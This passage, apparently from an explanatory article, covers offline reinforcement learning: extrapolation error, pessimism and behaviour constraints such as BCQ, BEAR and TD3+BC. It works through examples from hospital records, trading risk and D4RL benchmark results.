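# Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning and its limits against rare losses

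## Learning a policy from a fixed record of decisions

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision rule from a fixed record of past decisions, without being able to try new ones. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour as it acts and observes the results. Older papers call the field batch reinforcement learning, and some call it "fully off-policy" reinforcement learning.

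The usual example is a hospital, which holds years of records of each patient's condition, what the physician did and how the patient fared. Those records may well contain enough information to find a better treatment rule than the one the physicians followed, but nobody would let a half-trained program prescribe drugs to find it. In their tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) suggest that learning from old records might be the only viable route in such settings. Robot makers face a milder version of this problem. Their robots can practise, but a home cooking robot would need trials in many different homes, and the old recordings already exist. A trading desk has a log of every order it placed and what the market did afterwards, and it would risk its own money on any new experiment.

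A good simulator would remove most of the difficulty. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) notes that accurate simulators are hard to obtain when patients, students or customers are part of the environment, because building one would require modeling human biology and psychology. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) places the offline setting between economics and engineering. The analyst receives a log and cannot change how the choices in it were made, as is usually the case for economists, but has the engineer's aim of picking a rule that will do well.

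### States, actions and values

Reinforcement learning models a decision problem as a sequence of steps. At each step the decision-maker observes a *state* s (such as a patient's symptoms and test results), takes an *action* a (a test, a drug, a discharge) and receives a *reward* r, a number that scores the immediate result. A new state s′ then follows, with probabilities that depend on s and a. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it chooses action a in state s.

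The *return* of an episode is the weighted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + ⋯. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. With γ = 0.9, a reward two steps away is multiplied by 0.81. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average return.

An offline learner has only a fixed set of rows of the form (s, a, r, s′). Whoever produced them followed a *behaviour policy*, π_b, which can be a single rule or a mix of many. For example, a hospital's π_b combines the habits of all its physicians, and often nobody can write it down.

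Many methods go through a *Q-function*. Q(s,a) is the estimated total future reward, discounted as above, of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Given a good Q-function, choosing is easy: in each state, take the action with the highest Q. To learn the values that belong to the best policy, an algorithm passes over the rows again and again and applies the *Bellman update*:

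Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

The maximum is taken over all actions a′ available in the next state. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. When the same action led to different results, the algorithm averages the right-hand side over the rows.

Suppose γ = 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and the log records three patients. The first arrived feverish, received drug A (reward −1, for side effects), became stable and went home early (reward 4). The second arrived feverish and received drug B, which ended the episode (reward 3). The third arrived already stable, and the physician kept the patient under observation for a day (reward 10).

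| State and action | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, send home | 4 | 4 |
| Stable, observe for a day | 10 | 10 |
| Feverish, drug B | 3 | 3 |
| Feverish, drug A | −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1 | −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 |

Drug A looks worse than drug B after one pass but much better after two, because the second pass carries the value of observation back to the decision before it. The resulting policy, drug A and then a day's observation, has an estimated return of 8, although no patient in the log had that treatment. The one patient who received drug A had a return of −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) call this joining of pieces from different episodes *stitching*. It is a large part of the case for using offline reinforcement learning rather than imitating the logged decisions. Levine and colleagues give the example of a robot that has cooked one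 soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers, and can work out from these how to cook one with onions and carrots.

### What trying an action does for the learner

The Bellman update computes one estimate from another, which is called *bootstrapping*, and the maximum covers every available action, including those that never appear in the log. Suppose a stable patient could also have surgery, which no physician in the log ever chose. A neural network Q-function still returns a value for surgery by extrapolating from the cases it was fitted to. If that value is 20 and the true value is −5, drug A's estimate becomes −1 + 0.9 × 20 = 17, and the policy chooses surgery for stable patients.

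An online learner recovers from this overestimate. Because it chooses the action with the highest estimated value, it tries surgery and records −5. Later updates lower the surgery estimate until observation is again the best option and drug A is back at 8. An offline learner has only a fixed log with no row for surgery, so the estimate stays at 20 and further training spreads the error to earlier states. An error in a value estimated from too little data is called *extrapolation error*.

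Collecting better logs helps up to a point. Levine and colleagues cite a robotic grasping system that learned an effective strategy from about 500,000 logged attempts, though further practice online still improved it considerably. But a policy can do better than the logged decisions only by departing from them, which requires some extrapolation.

A policy learned from a fixed log can make many mistakes even if the log gives the optimal action for every recorded state. Levine and colleagues restate a result by Ross and others about a learner that imitates those actions with an error rate of ε on states like those in the log. Over an episode of H steps, the best available guarantee on its expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the learner can also run its own policy and obtain the optimal actions for the states it reaches, the guarantee improves to Hε. For 100 steps and a 1 per cent error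 rate, ignoring a constant, the two bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake. They differ because one mistake can take the imitator to a state unlike any in the log, where the 1 per cent error rate no longer holds and more mistakes can follow.

### Ignorance and chance

An outcome can be uncertain for two reasons. A hospital that has given a new drug to ten patients does not know the drug's cure rate. After ten thousand patients it knows the rate closely, perhaps 70 per cent, but still cannot tell whether the next patient will recover. Statisticians call the ignorance about the rate *epistemic* uncertainty, which more data would remove, and the chance that remains in each individual case *aleatoric* uncertainty.

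For independent outcomes between 0 and 1, a standard inequality that Jiang and Xie use bounds the gap between the average of n observations and the true mean by √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95 per cent confidence, the bound is about 0.14 for a hundred observations and 0.014 for ten thousand. The expected squared error in predicting a single outcome is the squared distance between the prediction and the true mean, plus the variance of outcomes around that mean, which is due to chance. More data can bring the prediction closer to the true mean but does not reduce the variance. For a drug that cures 70 per cent of patients, the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, however many patients have been observed.

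The surgery estimate in the example was a case of ignorance, for which researchers have developed two broad families of remedies. The first uses a *behaviour constraint*, a rule or penalty that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, so that it seldom or never takes an *unfamiliar action*, one that the data contain rarely or never in the given state. The second leaves the policy free to choose but lowers the value estimates it chooses by, and lowers them most where data are thin. Choosing by such deliberately low estimates is called *pessimism*, or in many papers conservatism. If the hospital's algorithm had lowered its estimate for surgery from 20 to anything below 10, it would have chosen observation.

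### A loss that has not happened yet

A log can be misleading even when it contains plenty of data. Suppose the trading desk sells insurance against a market crash. The position earns 1 on an ordinary day and loses 5,000 on about one day in a thousand, independently of other days. The true average is 0.999 × 1 − 0.001 × 5,000, or about −4 a day, so the desk should not hold the position. But a log of 500 days has a 61 per cent chance of containing no crash (0.999 to the power 500), in which case it shows 500 gains of exactly 1.

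This is *hidden tail exposure*, meaning that an action or strategy carries a rare large loss that appears seldom or never in the sample used to judge it. Surgery in the hospital example was visibly suspect because the data had no rows for it. The insurance position, however, has 500 rows because the behaviour policy chose it repeatedly, and its results do not vary. By any measure of familiarity, it is therefore among the safest entries in the log.

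This case involves both chance and ignorance. Whether a crash comes tomorrow is a matter of chance, but the desk also does not know how often crashes come, and ten thousand days of data would very probably fix that. Nothing in the 500 days of data shows that they are too few, so a correction that looks for thin data has nothing to detect. A method that solves the surgery problem may therefore not solve this one.

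### How researchers score the results

In the offline setting, one can't test a learned policy by running it. In principle, one can estimate its return from the log by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would have been more likely to produce than the logging policy was. Jiang and Xie show that this method scales badly as episodes get longer. If each step offers two actions and the logged actions were chosen by coin flip, a fixed sequence of choices matches the log half the time at each step, so over 20 steps it fully matches only about one recorded episode in a million.

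Fu and colleagues therefore built their benchmark, D4RL, on simulators. The learner sees only a fixed dataset, typically about a million steps, and the researchers afterwards run the finished policy in the simulator to measure its return. The tasks include running robots, mazes, a robotic hand, a kitchen, traffic and driving. For the running robots, the "medium" dataset comes from an agent that practised online until its designers stopped it early; other datasets come from random behaviour, human demonstrations or mixtures. Since raw returns differ wildly between tasks, D4RL uses a *normalized score*:

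score = 100 × (return − random return) / (expert return − random return)

Scores are scaled so that a policy acting at random gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. For HalfCheetah, one of the running robots, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists reference returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135.0 for the expert. In Fu and colleagues' tests, plain imitation of the medium dataset earned a return of 4,196.4, which gives a score of 100 × 4,476.58 / 12,415.18, or 36.1.

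The same tests also applied soft actor-critic, a standard online algorithm, to fixed data. Trained online, it scores 100 on HalfCheetah by construction, because it produced the expert used as the reference. Trained only on the medium dataset, it scored −4.3, slightly worse than acting at random. The comparison is not quite fair, since the online agent also gathers better data as it improves. But imitation scored 36.1 on the same dataset, so the data had some value.

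Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Minari* that D4RL is still the default benchmark. They regenerated its datasets because the original simulator software no longer has maintainers. A score of 100 matches a reference expert, and policies can exceed it. A more serious problem is that many researchers tune their methods by running them in the simulator, which a hospital could not do. Fu and colleagues tried to prevent this by reserving some tasks for tuning and others for the final test. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, found that extensive and undocumented online tuning remained common, so published scores are often not comparable. When they made the tuning budget explicit, none of the ten algorithms they tested did consistently well across nine datasets. They also found groups of policies with mediocre average scores but occasional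 high-scoring episodes, and a tuner limited to a few trial runs was liable to pick one of these policies.

The benchmark offers little guidance on rare losses. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore randomness in the environment in depth, and they name financial markets and healthcare as examples of where it occurs. A newer suite, OGBench, includes robustness to randomness among its aims, according to *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026). Small numbers of test runs also make rare losses hard to detect. Younis and colleagues evaluated each trained policy on the regenerated tasks over 10 to 100 episodes, and a disaster that occurs in one episode in a thousand has about a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 episodes.

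## How errors about rarely tried actions end up steering the policy

In the hospital example, the network overestimated the value of surgery by 25. An underestimate would have done no harm, because the policy would have avoided surgery, as the physicians did. Both kinds of error occur, but overestimates do the damage because the algorithm selects the action with the largest estimate, which tends to be one with a large upward error. The Bellman update then copies that error into the values of earlier states.

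### Three sources of error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) introduced the term extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and traced the error to three causes. The simplest is absent data. If the log contains neither surgeries nor similar cases, the estimate for surgery can be wrong by any amount.

*Model bias* arises when outcomes are random. The algorithm treats the frequencies in the log as the true probabilities, and in small samples the two can differ widely. For example, a drug that cures 70 per cent of patients has a 24 per cent chance of curing all of the first four. Large samples can also mislead if the outcome that matters is rare enough. Because the trading desk's 500 days included no crash, the estimate for crash insurance was about 5 a day too high.

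*Training mismatch* affects neural networks even when the log has enough rows. Training minimizes the average error over all rows, so the network fits common actions more closely than rare ones. An action with 10,000 rows counts 2,500 times as much in that average as an action with four. Giving rare rows more weight helps, but not for actions that never appear in the log.

### The best-looking action

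Suppose a policy must choose once among 1,001 actions. Action A has a true average reward of 1, and each of the other thousand, the B actions, has a true average reward of 0. Each action's rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The log contains 10,000 trials of A but only 4 of each B action.

The average of n trials has a standard error of 1/√n, which is 0.01 for A and 0.5 for each B. A's estimate will therefore almost always lie between 0.97 and 1.03. A single B estimate is as likely to fall below 0 as above it. But Max Grossmann calculates that the largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest B estimate averages 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. A policy that chooses the action with the highest estimate picks this B, even though its true expected reward is 0.

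The trouble grows with the number of poorly tested options:

| Number of B actions | Average estimate of the best-looking B | Chance that some B beats A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.77 | 21% |
| 100 | 1.25 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | Nearly 100% |

With a thousand B actions, about 23 look better than A in a typical log, and the chance that none does is roughly one in ten billion. More trials of A would not change this, but more trials of the B actions would. With 25 trials each, the best-looking B averages 0.65, and one of them looks better than A in only about 3 logs out of 10,000. Without more trials, one can rank the actions by a lower confidence bound, which is an estimate minus a margin that is wider for actions with fewer trials.

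Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the option with the highest estimate will on average turn out worse than its estimate. They simulated a choice among three options whose estimates had errors with a standard deviation of 1. When the options were equally good, the chosen option's estimate was too high by 0.85 on average. When the true values were one unit apart, the average overestimate was 0.54, and the decision-maker picked the best option 73 per cent of the time. At two units apart, the average overestimate was still 0.21. The figures for unequal options come from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because a simulation error had made them too small in the original paper.

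Smith and Winkler's remedy is a Bayesian adjustment that pulls each estimate towards the value expected before seeing the data, more strongly for actions with fewer trials. Suppose we had expected the actions' values to scatter around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Four trials would then carry the same weight as the prior expectation, so the estimate for the best-looking B would fall from 1.62 to 0.81, while A's would stay at about 1. A would have the highest estimate in about 97 per cent of logs. However, the adjustment is only as good as the prior expectation. With a prior standard deviation of 5, the estimate for the best-looking B would fall only to 1.60 and would still be higher than A's.

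### A bound on the loss

How much can a decision-maker lose in this way? Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, proved a general bound. Let f(x) be the true value of option x and f̂(x) its estimated value. Let x* be the option with the highest true value, and x̂ the option with the highest estimate, which is the one the decision-maker picks. The *regret* is the value lost by picking x̂ instead of x*. Their Theorem 1 states that

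f(x*) − f(x̂) ≤ min over x of { [f(x*) − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)] } + max over x of { f̂(x) − f(x) }

Inside the minimum, f(x*) − f(x) is the amount by which x falls short of the best option, and f(x) − f̂(x) is the amount by which the estimate undervalues x. The minimum is therefore small if at least one reasonably good option is not badly undervalued. The maximum is the largest overestimate of any option, so it is small only if no option is greatly overestimated. (For infinitely many options, an infimum and a supremum replace the minimum and maximum.)

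The proof is short. For any x, the regret equals

[f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)]

The middle bracket can't be positive, because x̂ has the highest estimate. The last bracket is the overestimate of the chosen option, which can't exceed the largest overestimate of any option. Dropping the middle bracket and choosing the x that makes the remainder smallest gives the theorem.

In the A and B example, setting x to A makes both terms inside the minimum about 0, so the regret is at most 1.62, the overestimate of the best-looking B. Setting x to that B gives a tighter bound. The terms inside the minimum then sum to 1 + (0 − 1.62) = −0.62, and adding the overestimate of 1.62 gives 1. This equals the actual regret, so the bound can't be improved in general.

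The bound holds whatever causes the overestimate. The crash insurance, whose estimate is 5 too high, contributes to the maximum just as an untried action would.

Buckman and colleagues apply the theorem with whole policies as the options. A log of expert decisions makes the minimum small, because it gives an accurate estimate of the value of at least one good policy. It does little to reduce the maximum, which depends on every policy the algorithm might pick. Even a task with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million policies that always take the same action in the same state. A sequence of ordinary decisions therefore easily produces a thousand poorly tested policies, though a thousand poorly tested B actions may seem contrived for a single decision.

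The bound describes only the worst case, but Buckman and colleagues argue that real tasks will usually come close to it. Bad policies far outnumber good ones, they reason, and most policies have little data behind them, so a policy chosen because its value was overestimated will probably be a bad one. Their experiments fit this argument. They tested an algorithm with no correction for thin data on an 8-by-8 grid, using a table of values instead of a neural network so that the only errors came from small samples. They also tested a neural network version on four simplified Atari games. In both settings, the algorithm did well on data from varied, exploratory behaviour and poorly on data from a near-optimal policy, which left most of the alternative actions untested.

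### How bootstrapping multiplies the error

Now suppose the decision-maker faces A and the thousand B actions at every step, without end, and that γ = 0.9. Always choosing A is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The Bellman update adds the best-looking B's estimated reward of 1.62 to 0.9 times the estimated value of the next step, which also assumes choosing that B. The estimates converge to 1.62/(1 − 0.9) = 16.2, but the true value of the policy that chooses that B is 0.

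Fujimoto and colleagues derive the general rule for the value of a fixed policy in a problem small enough for a table. Let over(s,a) be the overestimate of taking action a in state s. Let p be the true probabilities of the next state, p̂ the frequencies in the log, and V̂(s′) the estimated value of the next state. With the sign arranged so that a positive number means an overestimate, their equation is

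over(s,a) = Σ [p̂(s′|s,a) − p(s′|s,a)] × [r + γV̂(s′)] + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) × over(s′,a′)

Both sums run over the possible next states, and a′ is the action that the policy takes there. The overestimate for one step is the log's error about that step, weighted by the values of the next states, plus the discounted overestimates for later steps. If each step adds 0.1 and γ is 0.99, the total is 10.

With a table of values, the total is finite, but an estimator that generalizes from one action to another can produce values that grow forever. Suppose the log records only one dose of a drug, 1 unit, which always earns a reward of 1 and leaves the patient's state unchanged. The rules allow doses of up to 1.2. The estimator is a straight line, Q = w × dose, and the discount factor is 0.9. Each update uses the highest estimate, which belongs to the untried dose of 1.2, so it sets w to 1 + 0.9 × 1.2w,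 or 1 + 1.08w. Starting from 0, w becomes 1, then 2.08, then 3.25, and it passes 500 within fifty updates. If the updates considered only the recorded dose, w would settle at 10, the correct value.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2021) describes a "vicious loop" in neural networks. Overestimating one action's value raises the targets for recorded actions. Because the network is smooth, fitting those targets can raise the overestimate further. The paper proves that this loop can make ordinary gradient descent diverge.

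Online learning can begin to go wrong in the same way. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) enlarged the part of an online agent's network input that depends on the action. The agent's value estimates began to jump, and large dips in reward accompanied the jumps. Performance still trended upwards, as new experience corrected the estimates.

Many networks behave much like the straight line in the dose example. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) explains that networks built from ReLU units, a very common type, tend to continue in a straight line beyond the range of their data. If the estimated value is rising at the edge of the data, it keeps rising as far as the allowed actions extend.

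The same paper reports experiments that trained networks on D4RL datasets using only recorded actions. Training used the value estimate for the next recorded action instead of the highest estimate, so the vicious loop could not operate. The experiments then searched for the action with the highest estimate in each state. Actions in these tasks are lists of numbers, such as the forces on a robot's joints, so each action has a length that can be compared with the greatest length allowed. In the medium dataset for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the greatest allowed length and the value-maximizing actions 0.95. In three other datasets, one with a robotic hand and two with mazes, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 to 0.84 and the value-maximizing ones 0.98 or 0.99.

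Layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal signals and limits how large its outputs can become, barely changed these figures. It would be surprising if the best action were at the extreme in nearly every state of all four datasets, but this cannot be checked from a fixed log. Full force is sometimes the right action, so an extreme action does not by itself prove an estimate wrong.

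### The Hopper experiments

Fujimoto and colleagues used the same one-legged robot to test what happens when an agent can't learn by trial and error. They trained their agents with DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains one network to estimate Q and another to choose actions with high estimates. In each of three experiments, one agent (the behaviour agent) controlled the robot and produced the data, while another (the offline agent) learned from those data without ever controlling the robot. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

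| Experiment | Data | Result for the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | The full record of a behaviour agent's training, 1 million steps, with heavy random noise in its actions to add variety | Poor performance and highly unstable value estimates |
| Concurrent | The growing record of a behaviour agent with lighter noise; both agents learn from it as it grows | Much worse than the behaviour agent in every trial; value estimates diverged |
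| Imitation | 1 million steps from a fully trained expert | Failed to learn; value estimates diverged rapidly |

The concurrent experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and the same data, so neither the quantity nor the quality of the data can explain the gap. The agents differed in their random starting weights and in which one controlled the robot. Only the behaviour agent tested its overestimates by acting on them, and its value estimates stayed stable throughout.

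Although the imitation data contained only expert behaviour, the offline agent soon began to take actions that the expert never took. It did so because the network gave these actions high values and the log contained no bad outcomes that would have lowered them. This is what we would expect from Buckman and colleagues' theorem.

Fujimoto and colleagues also found that the failure did not occur on two toy tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. DDPG learned both from only 5,000 steps of random behaviour. In such small problems, random actions cover most of what a policy might do. For larger problems they proposed BCQ, an algorithm that considers only actions similar to those in the log.

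The concurrent result also holds beyond one robot. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reproduces it on 57 Atari games and calls it the "tandem effect". After 100 million steps of training, the active and passive agents preferred different actions in more than 75 per cent of states on average. Yet the passive agent strongly overestimated some values in only about 12 of the 57 games. Exploding estimates therefore occur in the worst cases but can't fully explain the effect. The two networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took and less similar values to the others, and a modest error in ranking those other actions is enough to change which action ranks highest.

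### Sepsis treatment

A similar failure occurred outside simulation, with hospital records. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) applied a standard algorithm to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours the policy chose among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward came at the end and was positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

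The learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Physicians nearly always treat such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, so aggressive treatment was associated with poor outcomes in the log. The log had almost no examples of very sick patients left untreated. As Gottesman and colleagues explain, the algorithm rated something rarely or never tried above treatments with a known bad record.

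The estimated values were also implausibly high. Survival scored +100 and death −100, and 21 per cent of patients died, so the physicians' policy was worth about 30 after discounting. If nobody had died, it would have been worth about 50. The estimate for the learned policy, from a model built from the log, was 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays. Reweighting the recorded histories gave more realistic estimates, but they were too noisy to show whether the learned policy was better, and the median estimates for the learned policy, the physicians' policy, random treatment and no treatment were fairly close together.

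Extrapolation error may not be the only cause. If the records do not fully capture how ill each patient was, treatment can look harmful because sicker patients receive more of it. This is called confounding, and correcting for thin data does not remove it. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a multicentre study that used a pessimistic algorithm, states that the method reduces the overestimation of poorly supported actions but can't remove confounding.

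The AI Clinician, a better-known sepsis system, kept to more familiar actions because it could choose only among decisions that clinicians made relatively often, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. In 513 of the model's 750 patient states, clinicians had taken the recommended action more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, they had taken it 5 per cent of the time or less.

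## Keeping the policy close to recorded behaviour

The AI Clinician chooses only among treatments that clinicians gave fairly often, which is a simple behaviour constraint. Researchers have built stricter and looser ones. A strict constraint prevents extrapolation error but leaves little room to improve on the logged decisions, and loosening it to make more room allows some of that error to return.

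### Only actions in the log

The strictest version makes a single change to the Bellman update. Fujimoto and colleagues call it batch-constrained Q-learning, or BCQL. The maximum runs only over actions that the log records in the next state:

Q(s,a) ← r + γ max Q(s′,a′), over those a′ for which (s′,a′) is in the log

In the hospital example, no row records surgery on a stable patient, so the false estimate of 20 never enters the calculation. The best recorded action for a stable patient is observation, worth 10, and drug A keeps its correct value of 8, so stitching still works.

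Fujimoto and colleagues proved a guarantee for deterministic problems, in which an action taken in a given state always has the same result. For these problems, BCQL finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, and from any state in the log this policy matches or beats the behaviour policy. The log must be *coherent*, which means that every next state it contains is also the start of another row, unless the episode ended there. Otherwise the policy could reach a state with no recorded action to choose from. Logs of complete episodes are always coherent. The guarantee holds because one row gives the exact result of an action in a deterministic problem, so a policy that follows recorded rows has no extrapolation error.

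When outcomes are random, one row is no longer enough to determine an action's value. In the earlier example of 1,001 actions, the log held four trials of each B action, so BCQL permits all of them and picks the one that looks best in the log, as an unconstrained algorithm would. It also permits the crash insurance, whose 500 rows include no crash.

### BCQ

For a robot, whose actions are lists of numbers, the log will rarely contain the same action twice in the same state. BCQ, the neural network version of BCQL, therefore looks for actions that resemble recorded ones. It chooses an action in three steps:

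1. A generative model, which is a network trained to reproduce the recorded actions, proposes n actions typical of the log in the current state. Fujimoto and colleagues used n = 10.
2. Another network shifts each proposal slightly towards a higher estimated value. No component of the action may move by more than a set limit, Φ.
3. A Q-network scores the shifted proposals, and the policy takes the one with the highest score.

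Training uses two Q-networks with different random starting weights. To value a proposed action in the next state, the Bellman update adds 0.75 times the lower estimate to 0.25 times the higher. Suppose the estimates are 9 and 10 for one proposal and 4 and 20 for another. The weighted values are 9.25 and 8, so the update uses the first proposal, although the second has the higher average. The two estimates tend to differ most where data are thin, so this weighting adds a little pessimism to the behaviour constraint.

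The settings n and Φ move BCQ between imitation and Q-learning. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy takes whatever typical action the generative model proposes. With a very large n and a Φ that spans the action range, it searches all actions, as ordinary Q-learning does. Between these extremes, a larger n makes rare actions more likely to be considered. If the generative model reproduces the log's frequencies, an action that makes up 1 per cent of the records in some state has a 10 per cent chance of being among 10 proposals and a 63 per cent chance of being among 100. When Fujimoto and colleagues increased Φ on expert data, performance fell and the value estimates became less stable.

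Fujimoto and colleagues tested BCQ on the three kinds of data on which DDPG had failed, and on a fourth made by replacing 30 per cent of an expert policy's actions with random ones, adding noise to the rest and recording 100,000 steps. Imitation and the standard reinforcement learning algorithms did poorly on these imperfect demonstrations, while BCQ performed far better than the noisy demonstrator. BCQ was the only algorithm to match or beat the behaviour policy on all four kinds of data, and it used the same settings throughout. Plain imitation did better than BCQ only on the pure expert data. However, BCQ was somewhat fragile. With slightly different settings, its value estimates for one robot sometimes became unstable late in training, and the researchers suspected that the generative model had begun to produce actions unlike those in the data.

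### Matching frequencies or matching support

A policy can stay close to the log by taking each action about as often as the behaviour policy did, or by taking only actions that the behaviour policy sometimes took, in whatever proportions work best. The behaviour policy's *support* is the set of actions it takes with more than negligible probability.

Suppose physicians give drug C to 90 per cent of patients with some illness and drug D to the other 10 per cent. C cures half of those who receive it and D cures 80 per cent, but most of the physicians learned to prescribe C. In a log of 10,000 patients, 1,000 received D, which is enough to show that it is better. A policy that matches the physicians' frequencies cures 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 80 = 53 per cent of patients, the same as the physicians do. A looser rule might cap the *density ratio*, π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), which is how many times as often the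 learned policy takes an action as the behaviour policy does. With a cap of 2, the policy can give D to 20 per cent of patients and cure 56 per cent overall. A policy that only has to stay within the support can give everyone D and cure 80 per cent.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* that a learned policy should match the support of the behaviour policy rather than its action frequencies. In their extreme case, the recorded behaviour is nearly random. The best actions may be clear from the log, but a policy that must match its action frequencies has to act nearly at random too. Their method, BEAR, aims to exclude only actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold ε.

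Kumar and colleagues also derived a bound on the value lost, which has two parts. The first is proportional to the error in each update, multiplied by a factor that grows as the permitted policies stray further from the recorded states. The second is α/(1 − γ), where α is the most value that the constraint can lose at a single step by ruling out better actions. With γ = 0.99, a loss of 0.1 at each step can reduce the total value by 10. Lowering the threshold ε permits more actions, which increases the first part and reduces the second.

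In practice the behaviour policy's probabilities are unknown, so BEAR compares small samples. It draws a few actions from the learned policy and a few from a model of the log, and keeps the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of the difference between them, below 0.05. With large samples this measure would detect any difference in frequencies, but with four or five actions it can hardly detect the shape of a distribution and mostly responds to actions outside the recorded range. The claim that BEAR matches support therefore depends on deliberately crude measurement. Kumar and colleagues found that samples of four worked slightly better than samples of ten. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference in frequencies, gave worse results on medium-quality data, even after extensive tuning.

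Kumar and colleagues compared BEAR with BCQ on simulated robots, using a million steps of data from random, partly trained or near-optimal policies. Both methods did well on the near-optimal data. On the random data, BCQ did poorly, while BEAR did better than the average logged episode. On data from partly trained policies, BEAR did much better than BCQ, which often did no better than imitation. BCQ had succeeded on Fujimoto and colleagues' imperfect demonstrations, but those came from an expert with noise added, so most of the actions were near good ones. Even the typical actions of a partly trained policy are mediocre, so a method that chooses among ten sampled typical actions has fewer good options.

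*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) lists a score of 0 for BEAR on all three datasets from a simulated kitchen, where plain imitation scored between 38 and 65.

### A penalty on distance

BCQ and BEAR both need extra machinery. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with one additional term. Their method, TD3+BC, starts from TD3, a standard online algorithm, and trains the policy to maximize the average, over the recorded states and actions, of

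λQ(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

Here π(s) is the action the policy chooses and a is the recorded one. The first term rewards a high estimated value and the second penalizes the squared distance from the recorded action. The weight λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q-values, so the balance between the terms does not depend on the units of the reward. TD3 also uses the lower of two Q estimates. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this already reduces overestimation before the distance penalty has any effect.

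Suppose the recorded action in some state is 0, actions can range from −1 to 1, and the Q-values average 100, so that λ = 0.025. If the estimated value rises by 20 per unit of action, moving from 0 to *a* adds 0.025 × 20*a* = 0.5*a* to the objective, and the penalty subtracts *a*². The best choice is then *a* = 0.25. If extrapolation error makes the slope 80, the gain is 2*a* and the best choice is *a* = 1, the end of the range. The penalty therefore reduces the effect of errors in the value estimate, but a large enough error in the slope can still move the policy far from the recorded action.

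On 15 robot locomotion datasets, TD3+BC averaged 65.3 on D4RL's normalized scale, compared with 39.7 for imitation. It trained in 39 minutes, while a more elaborate method with nearly the same score took over two hours. Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but performance fell on some tasks at 1 or 4.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that average scores can conceal poor episodes. They ran each finished policy for ten episodes and compared the worst episode with the average. The two were usually close for policies trained online. For every offline method they tested, including their own TD3+BC, the worst episode was often much worse than the average. TD3+BC always takes the same action in the same state, so randomness in the policy can't explain its gap. Fujimoto and Gu suspected that the policies sometimes reach states unlike those in the log and handle them badly.

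The squared-distance penalty can be smallest at an action nobody took when the log mixes different habits. If half the physicians give a dose of 0 and half give a dose of 1, the penalty is smallest at 0.5. BCQ's generative model can avoid this by proposing doses near 0 and near 1.

The penalty also holds the policy back when the value estimates are right. In a test from *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an action is a pair of numbers and the best one is (0, 0), but the 10,000 recorded actions scatter around (2, 2). TD3+BC's policy stopped short of the best action, and we can use the formula to estimate the gap. The value of an action is minus its squared distance from (0, 0). Its absolute value averages 10 over the recorded actions, so the default λ is 0.25. With an exact Q-function, the formula is highest at (1.6, 1.6),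 only a fifth of the way from the average recorded action to the best one.

### Learning without asking about other actions

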